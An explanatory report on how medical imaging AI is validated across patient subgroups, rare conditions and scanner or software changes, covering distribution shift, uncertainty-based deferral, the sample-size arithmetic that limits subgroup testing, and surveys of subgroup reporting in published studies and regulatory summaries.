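# Checking medical imaging AI across patient groups, rare conditions and scanner changes

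## What is checked before an imaging model is used, and what can change afterwards

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of the skin or a microscope slide and returns a finding, such as "cancer suspected" or an outline around a tumour. Most are now neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune using images with known answers. Before a hospital relies on a model, someone measures how often it is right on further cases with known answers. Once the model is in use, the images it receives may involve types of patient, disease or machine that those cases did not include, and they arrive without a known diagnosis.

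### Outputs and accuracy measures

A classification model returns a score for each possible answer. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) describes these class scores as values between 0 and 1 that indicate how probable each answer is. A threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a mammogram that scores 0.6 for cancer counts as positive and one that scores 0.4 counts as negative. A segmentation model does the same for every pixel (or voxel, in a three-dimensional scan), and the pixels it labels "tumour" form the outline.

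Developers fit the model on a training set of labelled cases and keep a separate test set back until training is over, so that they can measure accuracy on images not used in training. After training, they use a third set, the calibration set, to choose the threshold or rescale the scores. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that teams often reuse the test set in successive rounds of development, which leaks information from it into training and makes the reported accuracy unrealistic. The names of the sets vary. Castro and colleagues use "validation set" for the cases that developers use to monitor training, while *The current landscape of machine learning-based radiomics in arteriovenous malformations*, a review of studies on malformed blood vessels, reserves "validation" for the final check. In this report, validation means measuring a trained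 model's accuracy on any labelled cases that were not used to train it.

De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran Mia, a commercial breast-screening model, on 55,916 screening examinations from one region of Scotland. They first used the threshold that the vendor had set beforehand, 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia's sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that a model flags) was 97.3%, and its specificity (the share of disease-free cases that a model leaves unflagged) was 52.7%. Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had called back 5.0%.

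Yet Mia's AUC was 0.95. AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so Mia could reach 0.95 by ranking the women very well, even though the threshold it came with was unusable at this site.

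The common measure for segmentation is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the model's outline shares with the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete agreement. Measures that pool pixels can hide a serious miss. Reinke and colleagues illustrate this with a scan on which the model misses whole lesions although its sensitivity, counted voxel by voxel, is nearly perfect. Pooling results across hospitals can also hide failures. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) describe averaging results without regard to which hospital or patient each image came from as a common flaw. Their paper, *Metrics Reloaded*, is a set of recommendations that a large group of specialists agreed on.

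### From patient to pixels

In mammography, a paddle compresses the breast and the X-ray tube fires at a chosen voltage. An automatic control ends the exposure once enough radiation has reached the detector. A grid in front of the detector usually absorbs scattered rays. Software on the workstation then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to produce the image that the radiologist reads.

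Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of British machines for *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* and found that every one of these steps involves choices. On Siemens systems, an engineer can raise or lower the dose at the clinic's request. Some of those systems image thin breasts without the grid, at a lower dose, and use software to compensate for the scatter. Makers offer several styles of processing, and a few clinics have their own. Mackenzie and colleagues also show two images of the same plastic test object, which the same Fujifilm machine took at almost the same exposure before and after an update to its processing. The later image has visibly more contrast.

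AI companies design their products for these processed images, largely because clinics rarely keep the unprocessed data for long. So a model's input has already passed through software tuned for human viewers, which may have discarded information.

CT and MRI add another step, reconstruction, in which an algorithm computes image slices from the scanner's measurements. A CT scanner measures how much radiation passes through the body from many angles, and an MRI scanner records radio signals. The hospital's protocol sets the slice thickness, the filter that makes the slices smoother or sharper, and whether the patient receives a contrast agent. The scanner model, software version, protocol and image processing make up the acquisition settings. The image file's header records many of these settings, although in mammography each manufacturer stores the processing version in a different field.

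### Four kinds of change

Castro and colleagues supplied most of the terms used in medical imaging to describe how the cases a model is used on can differ from the cases it was developed on.

**Acquisition shift** is a change in the settings used to acquire images. For example, four of the five Scottish mammography units had their software upgraded from version 1.7 to 1.8 at different times between 2016 and 2019, the period the images come from. De Vries and colleagues discovered the effect on Mia only afterwards, when they ran it on the stored images with a new threshold that the vendor had set on a sample of the local cases. At that threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% under the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% under the new software, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed below 10% throughout, so the upgrade had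 little effect on human reading.

**Population shift** is a change in the kind of patients. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used only women aged 40 to 49 to choose thresholds at which three AI systems each matched the radiologists' rate of cancer detection. When they applied those thresholds to screening participants of all ages, false positives rose by 130% to 232%, depending on the system. This is probably because all three systems were less accurate in younger women than in women over 70, so matching the radiologists in the younger group required a threshold that flagged more mammograms.

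**Prevalence shift** is the part of population shift that concerns how common the disease is. It can occur without any change in how the images look. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) uses a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for illustration. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model with those values flags 400 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so 89% of the flagged patients are ill. In a clinic where only 100 of 1,000 are ill, it flags 80 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so 47% of the flagged patients are ill. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are the same in both clinics, so checking them would not reveal the difference.

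In experiments on 30 medical classification tasks, Godau and colleagues found that the probabilities models attached to their answers generally became less reliable as prevalence moved away from that of the development data. They could correct this by rescaling the scores, using only an estimate of the new prevalence. This correction assumes that nothing else has changed. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out that a new scanner can alter a model's outputs much as a new prevalence does, and that applying the wrong correction can make the problem worse.

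The last kind is **an unseen variant of the disease**, which Castro and colleagues class under "manifestation shift", a change in how a disease appears in the body. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) created this shift by training a model to separate benign from malignant skin lesions without two subtypes, one benign and one malignant, and then testing it on those two. The withheld benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant lesions in the training data, and this resemblance seems to explain the model's most confident errors on the withheld subtypes.

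In practice, several things tend to change at once. Castro and colleagues describe a brain tumour model that researchers develop on a high-field (3 tesla) MRI scanner with mostly older patients, and that hospitals then use on ordinary 1.5 tesla scanners with patients of other ages. Diagnostic criteria can also change. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts this as the most severe form of shift, because the same image then has a different correct answer, and the change cannot be detected from the image itself.

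### Silent failure, uncertainty and deferral

A wrong prediction does less harm when it is flagged as doubtful. An uncertainty score is computed for each case without using the true label, and it should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. The simplest version uses the model's top class score, and others measure how much several models disagree. Deferral means passing cases with high uncertainty scores to a human, and the share answered is the fraction of cases the model keeps. A silent failure is a wrong prediction made with high confidence, so it isn't flagged and nobody reviews it. Bungert and colleagues describe it as a failure of both the classifier and the score that should have detected the mistake.

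Calibration is a different property, and easy to confuse with a good uncertainty score. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its observed accuracy, so that predictions made at 80% are right 80% of the time. Bungert and colleagues note that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many silent failures. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence. If it is well calibrated, 50 of them are wrong, and their confidence is the same as that of the 950 correct ones, so no threshold can separate them. The reverse also happens. A model may overstate its confidence everywhere and still give its errors the lowest values, and then deferral works well even though the percentages are false. (Calibration in this sense is also distinct from choosing a decision threshold, which mammography papers often call "calibrating" the AI.)

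### The proposal

Testing before deployment covers only a sample of the situations in which a model may be used. A hospital needs labelled cases for each combination of scanner, software, patient group and disease subtype it wants to check, and somebody has to think of the combination first. After deployment, most cases have no labels, and Castro and colleagues note that this makes accuracy difficult or impossible to assess. An uncertainty score needs no label, so software can compute it for every new case from any scanner. The proposal is therefore to use the score as a partial substitute for the tests nobody ran, with the model answering on familiar cases and deferring on others. This can work only if four conditions hold.

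**An uncertainty score has to rise when errors become more likely.** Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, distinguish uncertainty caused by noise in the image from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. In theory, the second kind should be high for images unlike the training data, such as those from another hospital's machine or of a disease absent from training. But they also report that neural networks tend to be overconfident on such outliers. A scanner change can also leave little trace in a model's outputs, which are all that many uncertainty scores use. In batches of 250 mammography examinations, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner changes by comparing the model's outputs with its outputs on reference mammograms, but at least 80% with methods that used pretrained networks to compare features of the images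 themselves.

**The threshold on the uncertainty score has to keep working under the new conditions.** The score may rank cases correctly on a new machine but be higher or lower across the board, so that the old threshold defers far too many cases or almost none. Thresholds for cancer scores have this problem. Schurz and colleagues set thresholds on images from Philips machines and applied them to images from GE machines, and the three AI systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. When thresholds set on GE images were applied to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%. A large validation does not remove the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care,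 and found a shift that required resetting the threshold. An uncertainty score computed from the same pixels has no obvious protection against such shifts.

**An uncertainty score has to work within subgroups as well as on average.** The three systems that Schurz and colleagues studied did worst on extremely dense breasts. Under 3% of the women in their screening cohort were in that category, and leaving them out made no significant difference to overall accuracy. An uncertainty score could likewise miss nearly every error in such a small group and still look excellent across the whole population. If no record identifies the group, as with an unlabelled disease subtype, nobody can calculate how well the score works for it.

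**Someone has to read the deferred cases.** Much of the appeal of AI in screening is the labour it saves. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial that Schurz and colleagues summarise, it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Deferral reduces that saving, and the extra work arrives unevenly because a new scanner or a software upgrade can make many examinations look unfamiliar in the same week. If the score defers a third of them, it may be working as intended, but the department still needs enough free readers that week.

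## Why no test set can cover every group, disease and scanner

Hospitals need an uncertainty score because collecting more labelled cases can narrow the gaps in validation but not close them. The number of cases required grows much faster than the list of conditions to check, and for some conditions no cases exist yet.

### How many cases one sensitivity figure takes

Suppose a model detects 90% of the cancers in the population it serves. A test set is only a sample of that population, so the measured sensitivity will land somewhat above or below 90%. With n cancers in the test set, the standard error (the typical size of that miss) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), and about 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For that margin to be 5 percentage points, n has to be

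1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.

Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of cancers needed, from about 138 to about 553. If 1 woman in 100 has the disease, collecting 138 cancers requires about 13,800 examinations, all with a confirmed diagnosis.

The figure of 138 depends on the expected sensitivity and the acceptable margin of error. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warns that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers and recommends calculating the required size separately for each model and setting. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated repeated test sets for 24 imaging tasks. A trustworthy interval required between a few dozen and several thousand cases, depending on the task and the accuracy measure. Classification needed more cases than segmentation, probably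 because each classified image gives only one right or wrong answer, while an outline can be right or wrong at every pixel. The simple formula also assumes that all images are independent. Test sets often include several images of the same patient, and ignoring this generally makes the interval too narrow.

Even a large test set can give an imprecise result for a subgroup. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 47%, give or take 2 points. Among the 1,696 images that showed a collapsed lung, it was 39%, give or take 25 points, so the true value could be anywhere from 14% to 64%. Only images with an enlarged heart count towards sensitivity, so the total number of images in a subgroup is a poor guide to how precisely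 its sensitivity can be measured.

### Combinations

Suppose a hospital group uses 5 scanners with 4 protocols each, and wants to know how well a model detects 10 findings in 4 age bands, 2 sexes and 5 ethnic groups. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 8,000 combinations. At 138 positive cases per combination, the test set needs about 1.1 million positive cases.

Patient groups in a test set will be very uneven in size unless somebody picks cases to balance them. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew 5,000 patients from American diabetes records. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by three features gave 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform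 sample size* considers a kidney-injury model for which a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

Even if all 8,000 cells were filled, about 400 of their 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance, since each has a 5% chance of doing so. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each cell, but that takes even more cases. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) applied such a correction to 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients, looking for groups in which two models that predict death differed in accuracy. The test data held 50,650 admissions, but only one subgroup, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had both a statistically clear result and enough patients to support it.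 Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest estimate, but there were too few of them to confirm it.

Images also vary in more than six features. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) lists more than 20 things that change how a microscope slide looks, including cut thickness, stain strength, air bubbles, the slide's age and image file compression. If 20 of them took two values each, there would be over a million combinations.

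A list of groups to test can only use features that somebody recorded. Bissoto and colleagues had unusually detailed records, with over 80 annotated factors, and still found differences in performance that the records did not explain. They used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups by similarity. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded features. Part of the wider range comes from the sorting method, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions, and the model called nearly every image in the 98% group positive. But two other groups, both with many X-rays showing tubes and similar devices, had similar recorded features and still differed in sensitivity by 24 percentage points, though one group's figure had a margin of error of 18 points.

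### Rare conditions

A condition that affects 1 in 2,000 patients will appear about 5 times in a test set of 10,000. If the model detects all 5 cases, its measured sensitivity is 100%, and the formula above wrongly gives a margin of zero. The exact Clopper-Pearson method finds the lowest true sensitivity that could plausibly have produced this result. A model with a true sensitivity of 48% would detect all 5 cases with probability 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. The 95% interval for sensitivity therefore runs from 48% to 100%.

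| Cases, all detected | Exact 95% interval for sensitivity | Patients needed at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% to 100% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 20,000 |
| 30 | 88% to 100% | 60,000 |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 200,000 |

A related shortcut, the rule of three, gives an upper limit on the error rate when a model makes no errors in a test. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model makes no errors on 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. If it makes one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 470 cases to keep the limit at 1%.

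The rule gives an upper limit on the average error rate, but a low average can hide a group on which the model always fails. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, the limit is 0.3%. If a disease subtype makes up 0.3% of cases and the model gets every one wrong, a test set of 1,000 still has a 5% chance of containing no case of it.

### Conditions that do not exist yet

All the numbers so far apply to cases that somebody could collect with enough time and money. Nobody can yet collect images made with next year's scanner software. For example, a test completed before version 1.8 of the Scottish units' mammography software existed could not have included images made with it. Homeyer and colleagues point out that a product's stated intended use stays the same even as its input images change because laboratories buy new scanners, preparation methods improve and patient populations shift. They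 also acknowledge that nobody can formally specify the full population of images a model will receive, which makes it hard to tell whether any test set represents that population.

A developer can still use results from tested scanners to argue that the AI will work on the next one, but the sample size for that argument is the number of scanner models, not the number of images. Acceptable accuracy on five scanner models counts as five successes, even if each model supplied thousands of images. By the exact version of the rule of three, five successes are consistent with the AI failing on up to 45% of scanner models. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 scanner models without a failure. Even then, the calculation assumes that future scanners are random draws from the same population as past ones, which is false when a manufacturer redesigns its image processing.

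### Underspecification

Good test results may also fail to carry over to untested conditions because the same training procedure could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a procedure underspecified. The training data provide no basis for choosing between these models, so which one the developer gets depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

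In epidemiology, for example, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts perfectly, but in the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and 15% with the second. More data from the early weeks would not show which pair is right.

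D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from training, and by more than the smaller sample would explain. Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. This matters for uncertainty scores because many are computed from the model's confidence, and how well that confidence matched accuracy on the new camera depended on the random starting weights. The same experiment with skin photographs was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more between models within some skin types than overall, but this looked like more than sampling noise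 for only one type, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

In a later study, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of disagreement on ordinary test images. They trained 50 models for each pairing of a dataset with a network design, again changing only some of the starting weights. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiments, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their 50. But the share of images on which at least one of the 50 disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2%, for one set of blood-cell models, to 50%, for one set of breast-ultrasound models. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a single differing model out of 50 counts as disagreement. "Indistinguishable" also partly reflects small test sets, since accuracy in one ultrasound set varied by as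 much as 16 points. Comparing models cannot reveal the images that all of them got wrong, and there were some of these too.

Validation therefore applies to one trained model, not to the training procedure that produced it. If a vendor retrains on the same data with the same code, the new version may do as well on the old test set but perform differently on a scanner the test set lacks. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) separate the uncertainty in a measured difference between two methods into a part that shrinks as the test set grows and a part, due to random starting weights, that does not. If accuracy varies by 1 point from one training run to the next, a difference of about 1 point between the methods stays unreliable however large the test set is. The researchers took the 1-point figure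 from studies with a few hundred cases or fewer, and expect the variation to be smaller on large test sets.

### Getting by with fewer cases

If accuracy depends only on the scanner and the finding, the 8,000 cells shrink to 50, and a test set needs 6,900 positive cases instead of 1.1 million. That is achievable for common findings, but it is hard to know beforehand which features to drop. In the chest X-ray data of Bissoto and colleagues, sensitivity was almost the same for men (48%) and women (46%), but it differed by 13 points between the two directions of the X-ray beam. A radiologist might have predicted the effect of beam direction, because one direction magnifies the heart. Including a minor software version in the list of features for mammography would have taken unusual foresight.

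A milder assumption is that every feature matters but the effects add up. If a certain scanner lowers sensitivity by 3 points and old age lowers it by 2, then sensitivity is 5 points lower for old patients on that scanner, and nobody has to test the combination. The six features then require 25 numbers instead of 8,000 (one baseline, plus one for each scanner, protocol, age band and so on beyond the first). However, some effects occur only in combination. Certain Siemens mammography systems image thin breasts without the usual grid and correct for scatter in software, so any problem with that correction affects only thin breasts imaged on those machines.

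Herlihy and colleagues show how to check whether effects add up by fitting one model with separate effects only and another that includes combinations, then testing whether the second fits significantly better. But an effect that occurs only in combination is hard to detect. With two features of two values each, it is a difference between two differences, and detecting it takes four times as many cases as detecting a plain difference of the same size. In the diabetes data, they found no detectable variation between groups in the rate of missed patients, and concluded that the groups were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

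Hierarchical models take a middle course, often described as borrowing strength. They estimate each cell partly from its own cases and partly from the others:

estimate = average + w × (measured − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is how much true sensitivity varies between cells, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of a cell with n cases. Suppose sensitivity averages 90% and typically varies by 5 points between cells. If the model finds 3 of 5 cancers in a cell, the measured sensitivity is 60%, w is about 0.12 and the estimate is 86%. With 138 cancers and the same measured 60%, w is about 0.79 and the estimate is 66%. Pulling the small cell's estimate towards the average makes sense if the low result was due to chance, but it hides the problem if the model really does fail in that cell. The method assumes that cells resemble one another, so it can hide the exceptions a test set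 is supposed to find.

Borrowing information across groups works well on average. Herlihy and colleagues used a version that predicts each group's result from its age band, sex, ethnicity and some clinical facts, and departs from that prediction only where the data support doing so. Their estimates were far more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) compared several methods and found that a hierarchical one was never the best on any dataset, but was the only one to beat the raw counts on all of them. The gain in certainty is modest, though. The intervals of Herlihy and colleagues were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones, which is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many cases, or 9 or 10 Hispanic women over 80 instead of 6.

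Unlabelled cases and data from other organisations can also make subgroup estimates more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a method that adds unlabelled cases by predicting their missing outcomes. It roughly halved the variance of subgroup estimates in one audit of health records and one of medical images. If the labelled cases are representative of the unlabelled ones, this is like doubling the number of labelled cases, and it would reduce the number needed from 1.1 million to about 550,000. *SureMap* (2024) describes how organisations that bought the same model can improve their own subgroup estimates by sharing summary statistics. This would help hospitals most when their patients and equipment are similar. Neither method provides information about a cell for which nobody has any cases.

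### Stress tests, synthetic images and repeated local validation

A stress test checks a model under conditions chosen because they might make it fail. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: measuring accuracy separately by subgroup, measuring it on data that differ in a specific way (a new camera, or added noise), and changing a single image to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a tester using the third kind could process the same raw mammogram in two styles and compare the model's scores. The breast is the same in both images, so any difference comes from the processing. A few hundred such pairs can reveal a dependence on processing that would take thousands of separate patients to measure, and the tester doesn't need to know the patients' diagnoses.

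Stress testing relies on the tester thinking of the right change and imitating it faithfully, and it gives little assurance about changes nobody tried. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one model on everyday photographs and tested them on blurred, pixelated and otherwise degraded versions. A copy's performance on one kind of damage barely predicted its performance on another. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a review of AI in animal medicine, reports no consensus on what stress testing includes, so a claim that a model passed means little without a list of the tests.

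Synthetic data could fill empty cells more directly. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) train a generator on the real test set, use it to produce extra cases for a small subgroup, and measure accuracy on those. In their experiments, mostly on tables of personal data rather than images, this gave better estimates for small groups than the real cases alone. The generator helps because it learns patterns from all the cases and applies them to the small group. This is a form of borrowing strength, and it fails in the same way when the group is truly different from the rest.

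Their method can also simulate shifts, assuming that only the chosen features become more or less common and everything else keeps its usual relation to them. This assumption suits an ageing population, where old patients become more common but look the same on scans as before, but not a new scanner, which changes how the same patient looks. Homeyer and colleagues advise against using any synthetic images in test sets, because every technique for making them simplifies real variation and can bias the result.

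The remaining option is to test models in the clinical settings where they will be used, as D'Amour and colleagues conclude developers should. A hospital with one scanner and one protocol needs to cover only 400 of the 8,000 cells, and it can repeat the test after every upgrade to check software that did not exist when the developer ran the original tests. Local testing can also detect some failures quickly. With 500 examinations, the margin of error on a 10% recall rate is under 3 percentage points, so a Scottish unit watching Mia's recall rate could have noticed the jump within weeks of the software upgrade.

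Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. A unit that screens 20,000 women a year, with 7 cancers per 1,000, sees 140 cancers, so it needs a year to measure overall sensitivity to within 5 points, and several years for any one age band. Some of the cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed are found only later, when symptoms appear. Repeated local validation depends on conditions staying the same long enough to collect those cases, and the next software upgrade may come first.

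## Surveys of published validations and installed scanners

Most published validations of commercial imaging AI give one accuracy figure for all patients. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched PubMed and a register of products approved for sale in Europe for studies that tested a commercial radiology product on patients from outside its development data. By November 2024 they had found 545 studies, covering 252 products. Only 77 of the studies (14%) broke down both patient numbers and the product's accuracy by at least one of sex, age band or ethnicity.

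### Subgroup results in published studies

| Characteristic | Studies giving group sizes | Studies giving accuracy by group | Studies giving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The figures for sex cover 453 studies, because the other 92 concerned organs such as the breast or prostate, where comparing the sexes makes no sense. Sex is the easiest characteristic to record, yet only about one in six of the studies that counted men and women compared the product's accuracy between them. Twenty-seven studies gave accuracy by age band but not the number of patients in each band, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

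The 77 studies covered 52 products, so about four in five products had no study that gave both figures. More than half of the products had only one study of any kind. Lunit Insight CXR, a program for reading chest X-rays, had 34 studies, 16 of which gave accuracy for at least one subgroup.

Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement over time in how often studies reported accuracy by subgroup. The odds rose by about 4% per publication year, but the 95% interval runs from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer-funded studies were no more likely than others to report it, although that interval is also wide. Research on eye disease shows a similar lack of progress. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers 268 studies, and the share that reported race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in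 2023.

An overall figure puts surprisingly weak limits on what happens in a subgroup. Suppose a product has an overall sensitivity of S, and a subgroup makes up a share x of the diseased patients. In the worst case, every patient the product misses belongs to that subgroup, and sensitivity in the subgroup is

1 − (1 − S) / x,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The published sensitivities of Lunit Insight CXR averaged 84%. With women at 47% of patients, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients made up 14% of a typical dataset that recorded ethnicity, and for a group of that size an overall sensitivity of 86% is compatible with missing every diseased patient in it. Even an overall 95% allows a figure of 64% in the group.

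These figures are arithmetic limits, not estimates. A product would reach them only if it found every diseased patient outside the subgroup. The calculation also assumes that the disease is equally common in all groups, because Walston and colleagues used each group's share of all patients rather than its share of diseased patients.

Many datasets are too small to compare results between patient groups, even if studies published the size of each group so that other researchers could request the results later. Walston and colleagues examined 21 tuberculosis datasets from 16 studies and estimated that detecting a 10-point difference in sensitivity between men and women takes about 140 tuberculosis patients of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 datasets (67%) probably had too few. One of them contained 5,887 people, but only 0.3%, about 18, had tuberculosis. The standard is lenient, since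 detecting a 5-point difference would take about 560 patients of each sex. Walston and colleagues chose tuberculosis because its studies usually report how common the disease was, so the proportion of datasets that are too small could differ for other conditions.

One member of the team designed and carried out the review, which may have affected the selection of studies. The 14% figure could therefore be somewhat off, but only a very large error would change the overall conclusion.

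### Subgroup details in regulators' documents

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it authorises. Researchers have reviewed these summaries several times, and one review covered 692 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2023, about three-quarters of them in radiology. According to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data. Bissoto and colleagues cite the same review as finding that fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups. That figure counts summaries that gave ages at all, whether or not they gave accuracy by age.

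*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers almost the same list, with 691 devices, and found a similarly low share of summaries, 4.5%, that reported demographic characteristics. All 31 of those summaries gave the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so the figure is probably close to a count of ethnicity reporting. Fewer than half of all the summaries gave a sample size, and among those the median was 300. If half of those 300 people had the disease, the test would be just large enough to measure overall sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, but too small to measure it as precisely in subgroups. Only 18% of the summaries gave the study sites, and the median number of sites was four.

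Newer summaries contain more detail. Almarie and colleagues read the summaries of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that 15.5% reported race or ethnicity and 43.5% reported sex. The rise from 3.6% to 15.5% is probably real, but the two figures come from different teams with different rules for what counts as reporting. Both figures also cover only whether a summary described the patients in the test data, not how well the device worked for them.

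Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The documents for 218 of them stated that nobody had done a clinical performance study, and those for another 180 didn't mention whether there was one. Of the 505 devices with a study, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups, or 16% and 13% of all 903. Windecker and colleagues counted descriptive details of the groups as subgroup information, so the share with accuracy by group may be lower still. The list has since grown to 1,614 entries, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, and these reviews do not cover the newest ones.

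Some trials exclude certain patients by design. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a radiology news report, quotes a researcher's finding that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients and nearly all excluded children. The gap in testing is certain for those trials, but elsewhere a missing subgroup result may only mean that the company kept it private. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the study behind the news report, lists as a limitation that public registers may undercount manufacturers' internal validation studies.

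A survey of documents can show what a hospital is able to check before it buys a product, but not whether the product works worse for groups nobody reported on or whether any patient was harmed. Walston and colleagues state that they didn't measure differences in performance and don't dispute the published results.

### Scanner makers in validation reports

The surveys above mostly cover age, sex and ethnicity, which may not be the features that affect a model most. Bissoto and colleagues grouped chest X-rays by similarity and found that the groups were associated most strongly with how the image was taken, such as the direction of the beam, and only weakly with most patient characteristics. A survey that counts only demographic reporting could rate a validation highly even if it used a single scanner.

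*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts (official product leaflets) of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None of the inserts gave accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity. Four named the makers of the scanners used in testing, and three of those gave results for each maker.

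One of the three is a Siemens program that marks possible lung nodules on CT. In a test on 232 cases, its sensitivity was 65% to 69% on every make of scanner. False positives varied much more, with 1.3 per patient on Canon scanners, 1.5 on Philips, 2.0 on GE and 2.9 on Siemens. (These figures come from the paper's table; the text gives 2.0 as the top of the range.) Radiologists at a hospital with Siemens scanners might therefore have to dismiss twice as many false marks as colleagues elsewhere. But different patients were scanned on each make, possibly at different hospitals, so the scanner may not be the cause.

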